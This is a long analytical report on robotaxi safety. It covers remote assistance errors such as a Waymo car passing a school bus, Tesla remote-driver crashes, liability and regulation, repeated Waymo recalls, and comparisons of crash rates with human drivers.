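The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither is likely to explain the mistake. The agent worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents hold foreign licences. The delay for Waymo's American staff is usually a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were still extended when the car moved off. The office also asked why the car followed the advice, which is harder to answer.

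### How much should a "No" count?

The NTSB has not published the software's confidence level before it sent the question, what the agent saw, or how long the agent took to reply. But the car had stopped, and the question named the right object, so the software had at least identified the right answer as a possibility. The agent's one-word reply overrode whatever evidence had made the car stop.

A calculation with invented figures suggests how much weight the word deserved. Suppose the car's own evidence gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

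$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

An 8% chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus is far too high when the car could wait for the bus to leave. If the car's own evidence had been no better than a coin toss, the chance would be 1%. A car that simply accepts the remote human's answer acts as if the chance were zero in both cases.

A second opinion would help, but only if the second agent does not make the same mistake for the same reason:

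| Evidence | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| The car's own estimate | 90% |
| One agent answers "No" | 8% |
| Two agents answer "No", with independent errors | 0.1% |
| Two agents answer "No", with half of each agent's errors shared | 4% |

If sunlight washes out the flashing lights on the video, a second agent watching the same video will have the same problem. A useful second check therefore needs different evidence, such as another camera, a few more seconds of video or the car's own continued observation of the stop arms. It also needs a rule for when the checks disagree. The sensible rule here would keep the car where it is, since a wrong "No" could lead to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" would only cause a short delay.

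The question may have made a mistake more likely because it asked two things at once, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" does not show which part the agent is denying. If the agent had answered separately that this was a school bus and that its lights were off, the software could have compared the second answer with its own detection of flashing red lights. Four vehicles had also passed the bus before the agent replied. If the agent saw them, they may have made it seem that nobody had to stop.

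Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, which gives the comparison some support. But at that scale, even good agents will regularly make mistakes. If the cars sent agents 200 questions a week about buses with active signals and 1% of the answers were wrong, the cars would receive two wrong answers a week, or about 70 in a school year.

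### A red light in San Francisco

In an earlier case, a car followed a wrong instruction from a remote human but avoided some of the consequences by braking. In January 2024, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when it started to move forward. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), describes what followed. As the car entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. There was no contact, and Waymo reported no injuries.

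The filing gives no reason for the car moving on red and mentions no remote instruction. Koopman, citing a Forbes article, attributes the movement to an incorrect command from a remote operator. His explanation fits the filing's account, in which the car was stopped and then set off against the light. The filing lists the type of driver or operator as "None". That may well be correct under SAE's definitions, since a remote assistant is not a driver, but it means a reader of the federal record would not learn that a human had contributed.

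The car evidently could not use the traffic light to reject the command, but it detected the moped and braked. The braking probably prevented a collision, but it came too late to keep the rider from falling.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars themselves, so their mistakes lead directly to collisions. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relaying the news site Electrek, counts five in Tesla's reports to NHTSA:

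| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

In the first two cases, a safety monitor in the car had asked for support. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car in July 2025 would not move forward, so the remote operator took control, accelerated and turned left into the fence. In Tesla's filing, included in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the operator in January 2026 drove straight ahead into the barricade and scraped the car's front left wing and tyre. It is unclear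 from either account whether the monitor tried to brake.

The Houston car had stopped in a dead-end street with nobody on board. According to the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the operator was guiding it out when it went onto the grass and struck what Tesla calls a "hidden" stump. Someone standing beside the car might have seen the stump, though tall grass could have hidden it from anyone.

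All five collisions happened below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. The limit made them less severe but could not prevent them. The three most recent happened at 2 mph or less, possibly because of more careful driving or just because the spaces were tight.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is unavoidable, because crash reports omit uneventful interventions. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The five cases are about 14% of the 36 robotaxi incidents Tesla had reported by September 2026, a noticeable share for an activity Tesla describes as a last resort, although the damage was mostly slight.

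The official data also record these cases inconsistently. The January filing lists the driver or operator type as "None", even though its narrative describes a "teleoperator" who took over the controls. The Houston filing has "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the same field. Both list the ADS as "Verified Engaged". Anyone who searched the structured fields for remote drivers would have missed the January crash, and anyone who counted crashes with the ADS engaged would have attributed both to the software. Tesla kept the narratives confidential until May 2026, so the public could not have corrected either mistake before then.

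### Can the car refuse bad advice?

All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its car "would not act upon" such guidance. Waymo promised much less, writing that its system "can also reject" suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". The Austin incident contradicts the broader assurance that Markey's office drew from the seven replies, but it is consistent with Waymo's wording, because a car that can reject advice may still accept bad advice.

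The difficulty is logical as well as technical, because a car that asks a human a question has little basis for rejecting the answer. For example, a car might wait when it is at least 99% sure that a bus has active signals, drive on when it is at least 99% sure that the bus doesn't, and ask a human in between. To reject a wrong "No", the car would need strong evidence that the signals are active, but with that evidence it would have waited without asking.

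The car can still veto the human's answer in two cases, provided that its software does not let that answer replace its own estimate. The car may get new evidence after requesting help, for instance when a stop arm swings into clear view or a child steps out from behind the bus. Or it may already have been fairly confident in its estimate and requested only confirmation, as Waymo says its cars sometimes do.

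There are two possible explanations for what happened in Austin. If the car's software had no confident answer of its own, it had no basis for rejecting the agent's answer, and the promised protection did not exist for that question. If it had a fairly confident answer and requested confirmation, the protection was available but failed. The second case would reflect worse on Waymo's engineering but would be easier to fix.

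A car can more readily reject advice that conflicts with something it detects independently of the question:

| Wrong advice | What the car needs in order to reject it | Can it reject the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Take this path", with a cyclist in the way | Detection of the cyclist | Usually |
| "Turn into this street", which is one-way | A correct map or a legible sign | Usually |
| "Go", with the light red and a moped approaching | Detection of the moped | Yes, though perhaps only after it has moved |
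| "The bus's signals are off" | Certainty about the signals | Hardly, if that is why it asked |
| "That shape is a shadow" | Certainty about the shape | Hardly, and the answer may remove the shape from its model |
| "Nobody is under the car" | A view under the car | No, without such a view |

The companies' assurance is therefore sound for the cases in the first rows of the table, which probably include most proposed paths. Waymo's video of a car waiting for a cyclist despite an agent's suggested route is one example. The assurance is weakest for questions of interpretation, where a human's answer matters most.

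An obstacle check also cannot enforce rules that protect people who are not yet in view. The road beside the school bus may have been empty when the Waymo car passed. Drivers have to stop because a child might run out from in front of the bus, and by the time a car detects the child, it may be too late to brake.

A remote driver's commands bypass the planning software that could check a remote assistant's advice, so the car can veto them only if it has a separate safeguard between the driver and the brakes. Tesla did not state in its filings whether such a safeguard was active when its cars hit the fence and the barricade.

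### Who should answer for the mistake?

When a taxi driver passes a stopped school bus, the driver gets the ticket. In Austin, the car passed the bus after a worker in Michigan gave it false information. A company had written the question, trained the worker and built the software that accepted the answer.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer of the driving system responsible for any negligent driving while the system is engaged. If a remote assistant gives bad advice, he argues, the computer is still at fault for accepting it. A computer that cannot handle the situation should hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the car safe during the transition. Either the computer or one human would then always be fully in charge. Where neither a capable computer nor a remote driver is feasible, he would put a safety driver back in the car.

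This approach is attractive because it holds responsible the party that can change the software, the question put to the remote human, and the rule for handling disagreement. It is also consistent with the companies' own claims. If the ADS does all the driving and can reject advice, as they claim, then accepting the advice was part of its driving. The approach works less well when one company builds the system and another runs the fleet, because the manufacturer would then answer for staff it did not hire.

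The case for holding the operating company responsible is that it chooses how many people are on duty, how long they work and how quickly they must answer. If it sets a target of a few seconds per request and agents stop looking carefully, no software maker could have prevented that. Whether the operator or the manufacturer is responsible hardly matters when one company both develops the system and runs the service. When they are separate companies, each can blame the other. The operator can claim that the software should have refused the advice, and the manufacturer can claim that the operator should have given better advice. Koopman would hold companies accountable for unsafe remote staff even if a contractor employs them.

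A third possibility is to hold the remote worker responsible. A careless answer can get someone killed, and fear of a penalty may encourage care. Koopman wants remote workers to be legally accountable if they are negligent or reckless, but he strongly advises against making them the main party responsible. He warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human takes the blame for a failure of the automated system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The agent in Michigan did not choose the camera view, word the question, or decide that one "No" would be enough. Koopman argues that holding such a person accountable would be fair only if the company had at least provided an adequate picture of the scene and adequate control over the car.

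The worst outcome is that no one is held responsible. Koopman imagines a car in Oklahoma, where the law treats the ADS as responsible for traffic violations, and a remote worker in Central America who tells it to drive on while a pedestrian is crossing. He concludes that "literally nobody" would be responsible for the pedestrian's death. This probably goes too far, since the family could still try to sue the company over a defective product. But they would have to show what was defective, and possibly no one would face the penalty that a negligent driver would.

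Replacing the remote worker with software would widen the accountability gap. Koopman expects some company, under economic pressure, to use a chatbot to answer the cars' requests, and Shi and colleagues note that future designs may include an automated remote operator. Nobody could discipline or prosecute the software, which strengthens the case for holding a company responsible for the advice from the start.

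### What the rules require

The terms for these workers' jobs are not used consistently. Shi and colleagues mention an informal document, discussed by a United Nations working party on road traffic in 2024, in which "remote management" covers remote driving, monitoring and assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues use the same term for activities unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. A licence requirement for "remote managers" would therefore apply to different people depending on which definition the legislator used.

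According to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a 2021 French decree allows "remote intervention", in which a person outside the vehicle can activate or deactivate the system, tell it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, or change its route and stops. The person needs an authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle. French rules also distinguish the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who verifies that operators follow the procedures.

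The ministry's non-binding document has the same problem as the companies' veto. It distinguishes an instruction from a command. The driving system has to take an instruction into account, carry it out without endangering anyone and remain responsible for the manoeuvre. Yet the document also allows for a remote human's action to override the system's own. If a French car had passed a school bus on a remote human's bad advice, its driving system would therefore have remained responsible for the manoeuvre. Since a driving system cannot be fined or imprisoned, a court would still have to identify a company or person behind it.

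The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, bars the remote intervention operator from driving, so Tesla's form of remote control would not fit that role. The regulation addresses human error more fully than the American rules do. The approval authority must assess the risk that a remote operator makes a mistake or misunderstands the situation, and the manufacturer's scenarios must include an absent operator. If the safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras that let the operator assess the scene inside and outside the vehicle, and passengers must be able to call the operator.

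German law divides the duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and the technical supervisor, and makes the keeper liable for damage regardless of fault. An injured person can therefore claim from the keeper without first proving whose mistake it was. The law also requires the car to refuse an approved manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, which is stricter than Waymo's "can also reject", but the car cannot meet this requirement if it lacks evidence of the danger.

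The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two companies. An "authorised self-driving entity" answers for how the vehicle drives, while a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board. The operator's duty is unusual because it covers detection as well as response, so the operator might not be excused because the car never sent a request for help. The practical effect depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

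In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in March 2026 that no federal standards govern remote assistance, which leaves regulation to the states. California adopted new regulations for driverless cars in April 2026. Under a state law that took effect in July, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. This is close to what Koopman prefers, because the notice goes to the company rather than to the person who gave the advice.

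Koopman asks the states to go further and require every remote operator to hold a licence for the type of vehicle, have documented training and regular tests, and work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the cars drive. A licence alone would probably not have helped in Austin, where the presumably licensed drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus. He also proposes that companies log which person took part in each exchange. This might help more, because a company that can trace wrong answers can find out why they happened.

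The EU regulation already requires part of this. A vehicle's event data recorder must store the ADS's requests to a remote operator and the operator's input. With such a record, investigators could establish whether a human told the Waymo car in San Francisco to go on red. The Austin mistake involved no crash to report. It came to light because the school bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district forwarded its complaints.

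## Why do failures return after a repair?

Waymo updated its fleet's software so that its cars would remain stopped for school buses. Two months later, on 12 January 2026, one of the updated cars passed a school bus in Austin after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo cars have also entered freeway work zones after a repair meant to keep them out, and driven onto flooded streets after the company restricted where they could go in bad weather.

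A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. Waymo sends the update to cars it owns, sometimes weeks before it files the recall with NHTSA. The filing describes the defect and the remedy, so outsiders can compare what Waymo changed with how its cars behaved afterward.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the bus's left side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

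Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

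Waymo deployed the repair between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions, but it attributed 12 citations to this behaviour. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. At least seven of these passes therefore either brought no citation or had another cause in Waymo's view.

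Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. But Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout had ended, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB lists two more on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's total was 23 by late January.

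The district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo declined. Koopman points out that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online tracking apps to steer them away from buses. Either measure would have protected children while the repair was unproven.

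On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair date. The agency will look for their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that the total number of incidents is not public and that the query is not a finding against Waymo.

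Most incidents could come after a repair even if the repair made them less frequent. The recalled behaviour had lasted about two months when the rollout ended, and NHTSA then had almost a year of driving to examine. In Austin, at most nine of the 23 incidents up to late January happened after 5 November. The majority that NHTSA found came after the repair must therefore include later incidents or incidents in other cities.

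Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters. The lack of citations supports this claim, because the 12 citations in the recall filing fell within about seven weeks. At that rate, the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November would have brought more than 30. But the comparison assumes that a violation was as likely to be cited in both periods. Koopman notes that Austin's reports came from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta depended on somebody witnessing a violation, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence in cities without cameras.

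### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes under construction and entered those lanes.

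A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News about a robotaxi trip through a work zone that month. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles over more than a dozen incidents, by the count in Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo says in its filing that the cars could drive at speed in a construction zone because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

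The version of 17 June described the planned improvements in general terms. According to the more specific amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also improves the response to emergency vehicles in such zones. Waymo added measures for planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car already in a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, although some press reports date the return to July.

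On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, for example so that a crew can clear debris ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

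California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action after May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company has not said how long the pause will last. It continues to test on freeways with people behind the wheel.

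Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, and calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The three cars in one closure ran the same software and met the same cones, so in one sense they do count as a single situation. But for the same reason, every Waymo car that came along would probably have made the same mistake until somebody stopped them.

### Flooded roads

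On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" before the flood carried it off.

According to the filing, the defect was a tendency to slow but not stop for a lane that may be impassable on higher-speed roads. The filing does not explain why the speed of the road mattered. Perhaps the designers wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic for what is usually a puddle.

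On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls so that its cars would avoid places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This became the interim remedy when Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. It makes cars less likely to encounter a flood but does not change how they respond to one. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Waymo told Transport Topics (2026) that it was working on "additional software safeguards", and it temporarily suspended its San Antonio service.

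Despite the restrictions, Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets later in the spring, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News. Either these were slower city streets, which the interim remedy did not cover, or they were faster roads where the maps and weather controls had failed to predict the floods.

### What the cars had registered

The three histories contain both failures to notice a hazard and failures to give it enough weight:

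| Incident | What is known of the car's behaviour | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then went on so as not to block the bus | Noticed but underweighted |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Stopped and asked, then accepted a wrong answer | Noticed, then dismissed |
| Other school buses after the repair | NHTSA is still looking for the causes | Unclear |
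| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure signs | Not noticed |
| Bay Area lanes, 18 May 2026 | Ranked other hazards higher "and/or" missed the zone | Unclear |
| Route 101, 5 November 2026 | Entered an active closure | Unclear |
| I-280, 6 November 2026 | Tried to pass the patrol vehicles | Unclear |
| San Antonio, 20 April 2026 | Detected the water and slowed | Noticed but underweighted |

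On I-280, the car very probably detected the patrol vehicles, since it was trying to get past them. It may not have recognized that they were running a traffic break, which looks much like a few slow cars changing lanes. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still often "can't understand context".

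Only the Phoenix ramp failures are a clear case of a car that did not detect the hazard. In San Antonio and in front of the school buses in autumn 2025, the car had enough information to stay where it was and request help. A lower threshold for requesting help might have prevented those failures, but probably not the ones in Phoenix.

In all three recalls, the software also prioritized one thing over another: clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, other freeway hazards over a work zone (in at least some cases), and continuing the trip over stopping for water. An engineer can reverse one of these rankings in a day while leaving hundreds of others unchanged.

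### Repairs follow reports

Engineers start from the failures somebody has reported, look for a shared cause and remove it. The school bus repair stopped the cars from ranking "don't block the bus" above "wait for the bus", and included other changes that Waymo does not describe. A car can still pass a school bus because it fails to detect the stop arm, misjudges whether the rule applies across a median, or acts on a remote worker's mistaken report that the signals are off.

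One fault can also hide another. Under the old software, the car on 12 January might have driven on on its own, and then the remote worker's mistake would not have mattered. A car that waits more reliably has more time to send a question and act on a wrong answer.

The work-zone failures changed form in a similar way. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at ramps to planned work zones. A company can handle many such closures by adding them to the map. In the Bay Area, the cars failed at a line of cones in the middle of a freeway, where the software had to recognise the closure in real time. The DMV treated these as recurring incursions into work zones, though different bugs may have caused them.

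Reports also give a biased picture of what needs repair because most floods and work zones, unlike Austin's school buses, have no camera pointed at passing cars. Koopman suggests that other companies ask how they would learn of such violations before somebody else publicises them.

### Ten repairs and a thousand hazards

Suppose a fleet mishandles 1,000 kinds of hazard, all equally harmful. The commonest occurs once every million miles, the second once every two million, and the $k$-th once every $k$ million. These figures are invented, but they have a pattern that is common in collections of rare events, with a few frequent kinds and a great many infrequent ones. If engineers completely fix the ten commonest kinds, they remove

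$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 1/k} = \frac{2.93}{7.49} \approx 39\%$$

of the risk, and 61% remains. At four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives, the number of failures falls from 30 a week to 18. The next ten repairs would remove only another 9% of the original risk, even if each took as much work as the first ten.

Most of the remaining kinds of failure rarely recur. The hundredth most common occurs about twice a year across the whole fleet, and the thousandth about once every five years. Engineers would therefore first see many of them only after years of driving, and each would look like an isolated incident.

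Repairs of rare failures are also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has at least halved the rate of the hundredth hazard, the fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a recurrence. That would take almost three years at the same mileage, and the software would change many times before then.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the hazards become rarer:

| Frequency of the $k$-th hazard, relative to the commonest | Risk removed by ten repairs | Risk remaining |
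|---|---|---|
| $1/k^2$ | 94% | 6% |
| $1/k$ | 39% | 61% |
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 8% | 92% |

In the first row, a company could make its fleet safe in a few months by repairing failures, while in the last row, ten repairs would barely make a noticeable difference. Outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to a real fleet without the company's counts of each kind of failure, including the kinds that happened only once.

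### New roads and new software

The list of hazards changes while engineers work through it. Taking passengers onto freeways exposed Waymo's cars to ramp closures, lane closures at speed and traffic breaks, which a car on city streets rarely or never encounters. The work-zone recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness probably existed long before regular freeway service revealed it. Waymo extended freeway rides to Miami in May 2026 and to Austin in September, each with its own road crews and weather. A flash flood across a main road in spring might rank 400th among hazards in Phoenix but tenth in San Antonio.

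Software changes can also make a harmless feature hazardous. Waymo's cars had tried to stay out of buses' way long before August 2025, and Waymo says this caused no trouble with school buses until the company changed how the cars predict other people's intentions. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was necessarily wrong by itself. Like Waymo's collision with the utility pole, this failure required several conditions at once. Cruise's collision with a San Francisco bus in 2023 also followed a new software release.

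Koopman asks whether Waymo's school bus failures were old or new, and finds either answer troubling. If the cars had been passing school buses all along, Waymo had either missed the problem or left it unfixed. If the behaviour was new, millions of safe miles on earlier software were little evidence of how the current software would behave around a school bus.

The evidence suggests that the August release caused some of the failures and that others came before it. Waymo blames the release, but in the same filing it says its engineers found the problem while studying "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened earlier. Atlanta's schools had also recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the release cannot have caused any that came before it.

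Every repair is a software change, so it can create a new hazard. Since June, Waymo's cars have been supposed to slow down when they may be in a work zone. This is sensible near a road crew, but the software will sometimes mistake a few stray cones for a work zone, and then a car that used to keep pace with fast traffic will slow down in front of that traffic.

### The case for fleet learning

Waymo and its supporters can answer that the cars do learn, and faster than people. The school bus update reached more than 3,000 vehicles within 12 days, whereas a human driver who learns to stop for a school bus improves only their own driving. Koopman reports that 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras reoffended, so punishment works well on people, but each driver has to be punished separately.

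NHTSA's earlier investigation gives the argument some support. It opened in May 2024 and identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Waymo issued two recalls, one over the utility pole and one over chains and gates. NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action, evidently because it thought the recalls were sufficient. Neither recall addressed the reports of cars entering construction zones, which the investigation had also covered.

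The school bus record since March may be stronger support. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so a failed repair shows up quickly, and one school term can be enough to confirm that a repair worked. Engineers get far fewer chances to test a repair for freeway closures. The cars had been back on freeways for more than four months before the incursion on Route 101, and during that time the June repair could have seemed successful.

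The number of incidents is also a poor measure of progress while the fleet is growing. Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled since NHTSA's October 2025 estimate, so even if its cars had become twice as safe per mile, they would still have about as many incidents each week. A larger fleet also encounters rare hazards sooner. In the example, the hundredth most common hazard would take a year to appear at two million miles a week, but six months at four million. However, passengers and other road users are exposed to each undiscovered hazard more often until engineers find and fix it.

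Broad repairs can reduce risk more than the calculation suggests. A rule that slows the car whenever it may be in a work zone covers many cone arrangements that nobody has reported. If the ten repairs in the example also prevented a fifth of the remaining failures, 49% of the risk would remain instead of 61%. The November incursion shows that even a broad rule has gaps, since it works only when the software detects a possible work zone.

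California's conditions for lifting the ban cover more than the failures on Route 101. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can stage closures and traffic breaks on a test track, or simulate thousands of them, much faster than it could wait for them to occur. But it can't test the "other" situations this way until someone has thought of them.

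## Do low crash rates show that undetected hazards are rare?

California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because of incidents in which nobody was hurt. Potter notes that Waymo was citing 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at the time. Both sides can be right, because the state was judging a hazard that had not yet caused a collision, and crash rates don't measure such hazards.

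### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
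|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars in charts. The intervals above come from applying a standard Poisson calculation, which treats the human rate as exact, to Waymo's figures.

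Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but about 17% of the human total, even though Waymo's rate for them is about half the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, explains that a type's share grows whenever its rate falls by less than the total rate.

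Waymo estimates that, at its current pace, it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Dr. Slotkin, a physician quoted in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, compares this to a medical trial that researchers stop early because withholding the treatment would be unethical. The argument deserves serious consideration because over 39,000 Americans die on the roads in a year.

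### The human benchmark

Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a Waymo collision usually involves only one vehicle from Waymo's fleet.

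NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

It also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. If humans have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown would be compared with a human benchmark of 4.8.

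Waymo's newest peer-reviewed study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, adjusts for the time of day, which the Safety Impact page does not. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reprints the company's summary. In a comparison matched by place, hour and day of the week, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had. Human crash rates rise sharply after midnight, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo's cars as for people. Ignoring the hour therefore probably makes the cars look less safe than they are.

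Waymo's researchers conducted both this study and the earlier one that supplied much of its method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo publishes the crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations, but outsiders can't check the mileage.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name.

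Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test, or might have, in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and its authors call their judgments subjective. It is also not fully independent of Waymo, since it relies on Waymo's mileage, and Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo staff.

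The two sets of human injury-crash rates, per million miles, provide a useful test of Waymo's benchmark:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes | Rate used by Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

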